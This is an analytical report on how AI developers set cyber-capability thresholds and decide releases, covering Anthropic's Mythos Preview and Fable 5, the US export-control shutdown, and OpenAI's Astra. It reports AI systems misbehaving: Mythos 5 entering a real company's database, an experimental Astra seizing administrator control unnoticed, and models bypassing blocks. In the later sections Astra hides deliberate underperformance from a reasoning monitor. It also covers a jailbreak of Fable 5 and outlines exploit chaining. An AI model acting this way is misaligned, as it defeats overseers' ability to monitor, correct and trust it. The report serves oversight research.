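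At OpenAI, the model would still reach High if it failed on the network, because either route is enough. OpenAI could go on training it under High security controls but would need safeguards against misuse before releasing it. It is less clear whether the model would reach Critical, because that threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and a browser is only one. It would make sense for the advisory group to order tests on operating systems, phones and server software next. If the model succeeded there too, the stricter duties for Critical would apply immediately, even if OpenAI had no plans to release it.

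Applying Google DeepMind's threshold requires both a test score and an estimate of how many attackers would use the model, how many computers they could reach and how much damage they would do. For a browser exploit, the browser's huge number of users raises that estimate, while fast automatic updates lower it. Two careful teams could examine the same exploit and disagree about whether the additional harm would be severe.

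Meta's second threshold depends partly on what defenders can do. If browser makers get the model before attackers do and fix the flaws it finds, attackers may have little left to exploit, and the unchanged model may fall below the threshold.

The word "reliable" in that threshold is also ambiguous. Suppose the model produces a working exploit in only one run out of 20, but that exploit works every time. An attacker would need about 20 runs on average to get one. A tester who applied "reliable" to the exploit would say the model had crossed the threshold, while one who applied it to the model's success rate would say it had not. The first reading is safer because an attacker cares mostly about whether the exploit works.

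At Anthropic, the model's skill with browsers would not trigger any specific safeguard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still restrict the model, as the company did with Mythos Preview.

The opposite kind of model, one that takes over well-protected networks using known methods but cannot build a browser exploit, would cross Meta's Cyber 1 and OpenAI's High but not Meta's Cyber 2. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a model has "crossed a cyber threshold" unless they also know the company and the threshold.

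### Choices between release and refusal

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model has several choices besides simply releasing or withholding it. One is to make the model generally available with ordinary safeguards against misuse, as OpenAI did in February 2026 with the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity.

A company can also release a model while limiting its hacking functions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, but OpenAI initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. OpenAI also staged the general release. Organisations in its Daybreak programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Staging gives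 a company time to watch for abuse while the model still has few users.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to vetted partners. A developer can also keep a model from everyone outside the company, as OpenAI's rules require by default for a model rated High until the company's leadership accepts that the safeguards are sufficient.

A delay postpones the release decision while staff improve the safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in August. A pause in training comes earlier and can affect models that have no release date. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident held up its largest training run until August 28. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic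 said it made this decision independently of any security incident.

These choices address different risks. Limiting who can use a model doesn't control what it might do inside the company during training. Pausing training can, but it doesn't affect a model that customers already have. After July, OpenAI had to deal with both problems, so it combined a pause and a delay with a limited release.

### Who checks the company's judgement?

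The main objection to this system is that companies write the rules, grade themselves and can change the rules afterwards. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, points out that OpenAI defined Critical, built the scale and assessed Astra against it, so outsiders can't tell whether the rating matches another developer's. The browser example supports this, since the same results led to different answers under different frameworks. The institute also credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount, including facts that counted against the company.

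Anthropic has also used its power to amend the rules, issuing five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of the changes were minor, so the number of versions is weak evidence for the critics. Anthropic described the April 2 edits as clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance. Version 3.0 is better evidence because it weakened the link between thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the trust, but nobody outside the company's structure has to agree.

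OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions should discourage a casual race to the bottom, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

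The rules have still led OpenAI to do things that a company would not choose for convenience. It gave its own model the most demanding rating, Critical, and delayed work on it. That rating also advertises a powerful product, so accepting it was not entirely against the company's interest. The same leaders who accepted the rating also judged that the safeguards were good enough for release, and the second judgement most needs an outside check.

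#### Published reports

Critics can use what a developer publishes as evidence. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The essay accusing Anthropic of failing to publish on time relied on the company's own system card.

But the company chooses what to leave out. In a later version of the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic said it had removed some text because it might help people misuse models or reveal commercial secrets. An internal Stress-Testing Team could read the missing text. Companies also usually publish at the time of the decision or after it, so readers can embarrass a company but seldom change its mind before the release.

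#### Outside testers

Outside testers can find problems that a reader could never see. METR and Redwood Research, which had also examined the Hugging Face attack, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

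Neither framework routinely requires outside testing before release. OpenAI commits to outside evaluation when it decides that a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when the risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model that was dangerous only because it could hack would not trigger this requirement, although the trust can request a review at any time.

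Anthropic's rules bar reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and require the trust to approve them. Reviewers see almost everything and can publish their disagreements. If Anthropic applied these rules to every major release of a cyber-capable model, it would address much of the complaint that it grades itself.

#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer for an extended period, could see raw test results before the company writes its report, ask why staff dropped a test, and check that a promised fix works. METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic is closer to this arrangement than the six-day review of the Hugging Face attack was, but it covers past incidents rather than a forthcoming release.

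This would be a stronger check on grading than a published report, because it would depend less on what the company chose to write down. It would do little about the other two parts of the objection, since an evaluator without a vote cannot change a threshold or stop a launch, and a company that controls access can decline to renew it.

#### Rules from outside

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that their own rules are not enough. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. In September, OpenAI called for international standards on what counts as high-quality evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

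OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to pass a set level, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom reports that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

The proposal is to combine perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because the scores come from the company's internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also does not directly measure whether a model can build an exploit, so a common cyber threshold would still need common hacking tests.

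Governments have also begun to set some requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document covers cyber offence, reporting on models and responses to incidents, but OpenAI still bases its management of the most serious risks on its own Preparedness Framework.

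## Why did Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview and then release Fable 5?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it would not make the model generally available. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5 to the general public, although that model's underlying hacking ability was at least comparable. Anthropic said the difference was that it now had safeguards to keep customers from using that ability. Three days after the launch, the US government issued an order that took Fable 5 offline until July 1.

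Anthropic held back Mythos Preview based on its own judgement of what its testers had found. The company confirmed in a footnote to the model's system card that no written rule required the decision.

### What the testers had found by April

Early signs during training suggested the model would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage the company's own systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. Staff got access on February 24, and a small team spent several weeks using the model to search for flaws in real software.

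In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision largely to this search's finding that Mythos Preview could find zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and turn them into exploits without human help. Carlini and colleagues, who did the work, emphasized the model's ability to combine several flaws into one complete attack.

A single flaw in well-defended software is often of little use to an attacker. The Linux kernel, for example, places its code and data at random locations in memory each time it starts, so an attacker with a flaw that allows writing to memory does not know what is stored where. A second flaw that allows reading from memory can reveal the layout, and the attacker can then overwrite the data that controls a user's privileges.

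Mythos Preview worked out such combinations itself. In one case it used one flaw to find the kernel's layout, a second to read an important data structure and a third to write to memory that the kernel had already released. It then arranged the memory so that a useful structure sat where the write would land, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues had nearly a dozen examples in which the model combined two, three or four Linux flaws.

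Browsers have several layers of defence, and the model got through those too. One of its exploits combined four flaws to escape the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another case, the model wrote an exploit and the researchers helped it turn that exploit into a web page that would let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel as soon as someone visited it.

Mythos Preview needed no such help to attack FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. It found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of the server. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but only 200 would fit in a message, so the model split them across six messages. An outside security firm had shown that the older Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with guidance from an expert, which Mythos Preview did not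 need.

That difference greatly increases the number of potential attackers. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. The researchers also gave it a list of 100 publicly known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Axios reported that in later testing, Mythos wrote an exploit for a disclosed Windows kernel flaw in 31 minutes. If attackers can do this within an hour of a patch's release, companies that take weeks to install patches are in much more danger.

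Even after several thousand searches of the Linux kernel, the model could not take over a Linux machine from across a network. All its successful Linux attacks began from an ordinary user's account on the machine.

### The choices in April

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone and watched for abuse, it would have been relying on new and untried safeguards, because Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, had none that blocked hacking requests. Mythos Preview did have classifiers that recognised suspicious requests. Anthropic used these only to monitor its partners' use of the model, because the partners needed it for work that the classifiers would have blocked.

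Anthropic could instead have kept the model to itself and reported the flaws it found. This would have reduced the risk of misuse but helped defenders more slowly, because Anthropic's reviewers could check only a limited number of reports, and the company could not search the private code of firms such as Microsoft and Apple as easily as those firms could.

A third possibility was to train the hacking ability out of the model, though this might not have worked well. Carlini and colleagues had not trained Mythos Preview to hack, and they thought the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

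Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers under Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expected models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools had done, but thought attackers might benefit more in the short run if developers were careless about releases. Anthropic restricted access so that defenders could start work before similar models became widely available.

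This argument justifies a delay but doesn't establish how long it should last. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it eventually wanted customers to have models of this class, but first needed to make progress on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. It did not set a release date, a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, or a number of flaws that defenders had to fix before release.

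### Nine weeks to general release

Anthropic released the trial model, Claude Opus 4.7, on April 16. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described the launch as a test of the guardrails. The model automatically blocked requests that looked like prohibited or high-risk hacking. Security professionals who needed that kind of help could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program.

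During training, Anthropic also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking ability while leaving its other abilities intact, but did not report how well this worked. The experiment may be one reason Opus 4.7 gave up early on so many ExploitGym tasks, but nobody has shown this.

A trial of safeguards on a weaker model can show how often they interrupt honest programmers, because real customers send huge numbers of ordinary requests. It is much less useful for judging how well the safeguards will withstand determined attackers, because criminals have less reason to spend weeks trying to bypass them on a model that offers them little more than competing models do. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it expected the value of Mythos-level abilities to motivate people to get around the safeguards.

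Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two versions of one model, appeared on June 9. The table shows how Anthropic handled hacking requests to each model in the sequence.

| Model | Launch | Who could use it | High-risk hacking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | Vetted partners | Anthropic monitored them without blocking |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | General public | Classifiers blocked them |
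| Fable 5 | June 9 | General public | Classifiers sent them to Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | Vetted partners | Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards |

When the classifiers reroute a Fable 5 request, the user sees a notice that Opus 4.8 is answering. Bloomberg summed up the product in its headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The headline accurately describes what most customers could get, but the model still had the abilities. Rerouting high-risk requests to Opus 4.8 also depends on that model being much less dangerous. Axios overstated the difference when it wrote that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these requests. In Irregular's long attack scenarios, Opus 4.8 succeeded a little under half as often as Mythos 5, so rerouting reduces the help an attacker can get but doesn't eliminate it.

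### Had the conditions been met?

Anthropic had met the conditions it set on April 7, as worded. It had made progress on safeguards and tried them on an Opus model first. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks when the tester did not try to evade them. But progress on safeguards is an easy condition to meet, and Anthropic alone decided how much was enough.

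When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic described the condition more strictly, saying that in April it had hoped for a general release once it had safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse". The evidence that it had reached this standard was incomplete. Testers had found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial period of testing. The institute may well succeed with more time, and Anthropic launched the model without waiting to find out whether it would.

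Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was impossible, so it aimed to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to develop that it could catch them before many people used them. This standard is reasonable for a product that people attack every day, since a developer that insisted on perfection would never release anything, but it is lower than reliable prevention. A single attacker with a working jailbreak could do serious damage before the company noticed, particularly if the target was important.

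Anthropic also had commercial reasons to launch. It charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models and expected very high demand. Dianne Penn, the head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic did set the safeguards cautiously, and they needlessly interrupted some legitimate users. But the speed of the launch left less time to learn whether the safeguards would work.

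### The government's order

The US government knew about Fable 5 and helped test its safeguards in the weeks before the launch. It was also working with Anthropic to deploy Mythos 5. On June 2, the president had signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. Anthropic had discussed the order with several departments while officials were drafting their approach.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive under export controls, the rules that limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) pointed out that this included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

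Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown late that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the letter.

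Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases under a law that set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts, but that this order did not meet that description. It also warned that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that, according to GovCon Wire, operate and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic confirmed this within hours of Reuters first reporting it, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic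 was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The dispute was over the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any problems. It did not mention the code that showed how to exploit a flaw until its June 30 account.

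The omission matters because Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block exploit development. Still, the later account found that much weaker models could write the same demonstration, which was a strong argument that the danger was small.

The government has said far less. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing on June 30 that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He did not explain in technical terms what the jailbreak could do. Researchers at the department's own testing center judged Fable 5's safeguards favourably, but this is public only because Anthropic reported it.

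The government's concern can still be defended, though officials have not made this case publicly. Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic considered too risky for general use, and someone bypassed them within three days. Even if the first flaws a bypass reveals are trivial, later ones may not be, and officials could not know on June 12 how far the technique would extend. That uncertainty could be a reason to take the model offline while experts investigated.

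However, the order did not address this concern well. It covered Mythos 5, which partners already used without the cyber safeguards, so a jailbreak of those safeguards did not change its risk. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Mythos Preview, which had similar hacking ability. The order was also aimed at foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, every American user could still have tried the jailbreak.

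Anthropic's account is more convincing, based on the public evidence. Anthropic named the models it compared, and anyone with the Amazon prompts can repeat the comparison. But Anthropic was defending its most expensive public product, and neither the full Amazon report nor the order is available to settle the matter.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic added the classifier it had trained with the government's help to block the Amazon technique. It also opened a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, and began setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. If such a team had existed in early June, the company might have heard about the Amazon technique and dealt with it before the government acted.

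Anthropic also promised government officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company staff to help with testing. It promised to tell the government quickly about important jailbreaks, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued work already under way, so it is hard to say how much the order achieved.

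Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had met the department's concerns, especially about access by foreign nationals. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers worldwide, and none of the changes it announced involved checking nationality. The restriction stated in the order had therefore ended without a public explanation. This suggests that officials mainly wanted the jailbreak fixed and more say in later releases, and used export controls because they could apply them immediately.

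*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic still had no rule specifying which jailbreaks could lead to another recall. The same month, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Both companies were now adjusting their releases to officials' wishes without a published standard for what officials would accept.

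### Was "too dangerous to release" marketing?

Critics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview to make it more attractive. The company's Glasswing announcement said that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread, though it did not use the words "too dangerous to release". It also named eleven large partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, which made the announcement very effective advertising for the model. Nvidia was also a partner, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has accused Anthropic of using fear for its own ends.

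The charge is that the model was less capable than Anthropic said and that the company did not need to withhold it. These claims need different evidence.

#### Were the abilities real?

Outside tests mostly support Anthropic's account of the danger. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* concluded from the AI Security Institute's results that the danger was real but more limited than the company had implied. ExploitBench later found an even clearer difference between Mythos Preview and the publicly available models.

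Some of Anthropic's most striking figures need qualification. In the Firefox test, nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, so the results showed that it could exploit those flaws very reliably more than that it could exploit hundreds of different ones. With both flaws removed, it still did better than the older models. Across the tests, it used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one.

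An outside tester also found that Mythos Preview could not discover a new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. Anthropic published these qualifications in its own system card, which makes it harder to argue that the company hid the model's limits. However, they received much less prominence than the claim about every major operating system and browser.

In April, outsiders could check few of the newly found flaws, but Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the withheld documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. For flaws reported by the day of the announcement, that meant by August 20 at the latest. Publishing fingerprints of the documents and a deadline for releasing them would have been foolish if the company had invented its findings.

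The claims at the June launch had less support at first. *Behold Mythos!* noted that independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were not yet available. For Fable 5, it cited the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scored the model four points above Opus 4.8 on its general index. That score is evidence of strong general ability, but not much evidence of hacking ability.

#### Was holding it back necessary?

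The decision to hold back Mythos Preview is hard to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened after a general release in April. The best comparison is GPT-5.5, which was publicly available with safeguards and did as well as the first tested version of Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's simulated company network. That result weakens the idea that Mythos Preview was uniquely capable. But GPT-5.5 was far behind at building browser exploits, the kind of ability that most worried Anthropic's red team.

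When Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after its April warning, it kept the unrestricted version for vetted users. The release is therefore not evidence that the warning was exaggerated, because the public did not get the same abilities. Anthropic was still vetting users in October, when it expanded its verification programme to three levels of access. The expansion gave qualifying security professionals fewer blocks on its best models, including the newer Mythos 5.1.

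Restricting access can also be good business because it lets a company sell a premium version to selected customers, so continued restrictions do not prove that safety was the only motive. The June order is better evidence that frightening claims can hurt the company that makes them. Anthropic had said publicly that models of this class could cause serious harm, and the government then treated one of them as a threat to national security and made Anthropic's leading product unavailable for almost three weeks. If Anthropic's motive had been purely commercial, it would have had to overlook that risk.

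In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 got into a real company's database during a test. It used basic techniques, so the incident is stronger evidence of the model's recklessness than of its skill with exploits. The incident also showed that criminals were not the only danger, whereas Anthropic had largely assumed they were when it restricted access in April.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April was defensible because at the time it had no tested way to block hacking requests, and an outside institute had confirmed much of the model's hacking ability. The evidence does not support the charge that Anthropic invented the danger. However, the publicity benefited the company, and it described the threat more broadly than the tests could support, particularly the threat to organisations with good defences.

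## Why did OpenAI release Astra after rating it Critical?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to release a model rated High or Critical if its leaders judge the safeguards good enough. The first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. The company launched it with the safeguards for that rating.

OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold but could not rule it out. Its models had been improving quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. A precautionary rating that turns out to be wrong denies some users harmless help, but wrongly withholding the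 rating gives the public a hacking tool with weak safeguards.

Precaution costs more at Critical, because that rating also restricts a model still in development. OpenAI faced that cost with Astra in August.

### Twenty-seven days

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model until then, as High. The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, better protected the model's weights, and said government agencies and safety organisations would test it. New versions of Astra also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as programming agents.

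The Critical rating caused only part of the slowdown. The two-week training pause after the Hugging Face incident also affected some of Astra's training, so Astra would have been somewhat delayed even with a lower rating.

On August 10, while Astra was still awaiting release, OpenAI offered vetted defenders an older model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. This version of GPT-5.6 Sol has fewer restrictions on security work, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. OpenAI rated it High.

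On September 1, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. The rollout began on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. The public version can review code for security flaws but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* in The Indian Express.

According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, Sam Altman told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to the safety measures. This is weak evidence that the measures were adequate, because officials may have lacked the time or authority to ask for changes.

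### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but the company suspected that the model was relying partly on memory. In one task, for example, Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to run its own code.

OpenAI therefore built the set of 20 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that were disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored much lower on this set, but during the test it found two zero-days and used them in its exploit chains. OpenAI began reporting both to the maintainers. These two discoveries are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because Astra could not have remembered flaws that nobody had published.

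Two other tests also reduce the worry about memorization. In one, a model must work out how privately written programs function without seeing their source code. With four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. The other has 22 targets similar to software that OpenAI uses internally, including programs that control which connections can leave a network. Astra broke into 10 of them and Sol into one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days. OpenAI says it does not rely on this layer of software alone to contain its models, but the result is still a reason for concern about containing Astra.

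#### The browser and the operating system

The rating depended most on tests in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a real target and a goal. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the target's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task).

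The first target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and built an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that version, which took another 12 hours. The final chain ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file.

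The second target was the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that Astra had chained several flaws together, but the system card published two days later describes a finished exploit that used a single flaw. Chaining flaws is harder, but the Critical threshold requires only a working exploit.

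Only OpenAI can confirm these two results. It withheld the names of the products and the details of the exploits because some computers may still be unpatched. This is a good reason, but outsiders can't judge how hard the targets were without that information.

#### Did Astra meet the definition?

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but the company's experts described attacks on only two. Irregular tested a wider range of targets, using 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let anyone read and change data in a widely used database without logging in.

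Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own results, but Irregular may have defined "fully hardened" more strictly, or given Astra less time and fewer subagents than OpenAI did.

Later evidence supports the Critical rating. In December, AISI reported a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. The models were told only to gain control of the research systems. This task is close to OpenAI's second criterion for Critical, which concerns complete attacks on hardened targets. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's results suggest a true success rate above about 70%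 on this network.

A typical successful run took Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A set-up mistake gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without passwords. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off a standard Windows defence for technical reasons. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

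### The argument for release

OpenAI's reasoning, spread over its August and September announcements and the system card, amounts to five steps:

1. Astra has Critical hacking ability.
2. That ability could cause severe harm in two ways. A criminal could use Astra, or Astra could attack something without anyone asking it to.
3. Safeguards against misuse make it hard enough for criminals to get the dangerous help.
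4. Astra's training makes unauthorised attacks unlikely, and monitoring can stop most of the rest.
5. The risk that remains is small enough to accept.

The evidence above supports the first step. The other steps need separate evidence, because a model's skill at hacking doesn't show whether its safeguards work.

#### Two ways to cause harm

OpenAI's worst cases include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on industrial controls, and an intrusion into financial systems that costs billions of dollars. After the Hugging Face incident, the company also had to include the possibility of a model starting an attack by itself.

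The list omits theft of the model. A thief who copied Astra's weights could run it without classifiers, account checks or monitoring. OpenAI deals with theft separately, through encryption, access controls and limits on outgoing connections. The omission matters less for the decision to release Astra than for the decision to train it, because someone could steal the weights whether or not customers were using the model.

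#### Misuse

The argument that criminals are unlikely to succeed in misusing Astra relies largely on its 91.5% refusal rate on jailbreak prompts and on tests by four outside private firms, which found no serious jailbreak. OpenAI reported the firms' findings but did not name the firms. Approved defenders also face limits on the help Astra gives. In Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests that fell outside the programme's purpose.

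This evidence makes the third step plausible, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's reasoning from these results to the conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI based that conclusion on an internal Safeguards Report, and published a summary of it. Publishing the full report would be a mistake because it contains details that would help attackers, but an independent reviewer could read it in confidence.

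#### Attacks that nobody asked for

For the fourth step, OpenAI compared how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved when something blocked them from reaching their goal. The table shows how often each model failed.

| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks a command as unsafe | Trying to get around the block | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a warning or an access restriction | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
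| A very hard ExploitGym task, with a second secret planted in the test's own machinery | Mounting a serious attack on the machinery | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board with instructions to misbehave | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office software, without instructions on when to ask for approval | Causing harm such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The third test imitates the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. Astra also solved 1.3% of the hard tasks legitimately.

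OpenAI also gave both models more than 54,000 tasks from its own programmers. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

These are large improvements in OpenAI's own tests. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the lack of failures in tests does not prove Astra is reliable elsewhere. The ExploitGym test, for instance, had only two planted targets. Yeni Şafak reported that an experimental version of Astra had gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. The launched version may behave much better, but that would depend heavily on training done after that experimental version.

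#### A weaker second layer

If training fails, monitoring is supposed to catch the problem. Another AI system monitors Astra's private reasoning and actions while Astra works for customers, and can pause or end the conversation. Because this monitor runs alongside the work, Astra can do damage before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from software developers, the monitor cannot connect one step to the next or stop the work automatically.

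Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, as OpenAI acknowledged at launch. In one experiment, researchers told the models to answer questions badly on purpose and to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of these attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

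AISI found related changes before the launch. When it told the models to write their reasoning in a certain way, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it ran out of time to test the model on long tasks with tools.

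These experiments show what Astra can do when someone tells it to hide something. They don't show that it wants to. But OpenAI presents monitoring as the backup for training, and the backup became weaker in the same model whose hacking ability rose. The fourth step therefore depends heavily on Astra being as well behaved as it looked in tests. A model that can underperform without detection might also be able to behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it. (The same worry barely touches the Critical rating, since a model that hides its ability would score too low, not too high.)

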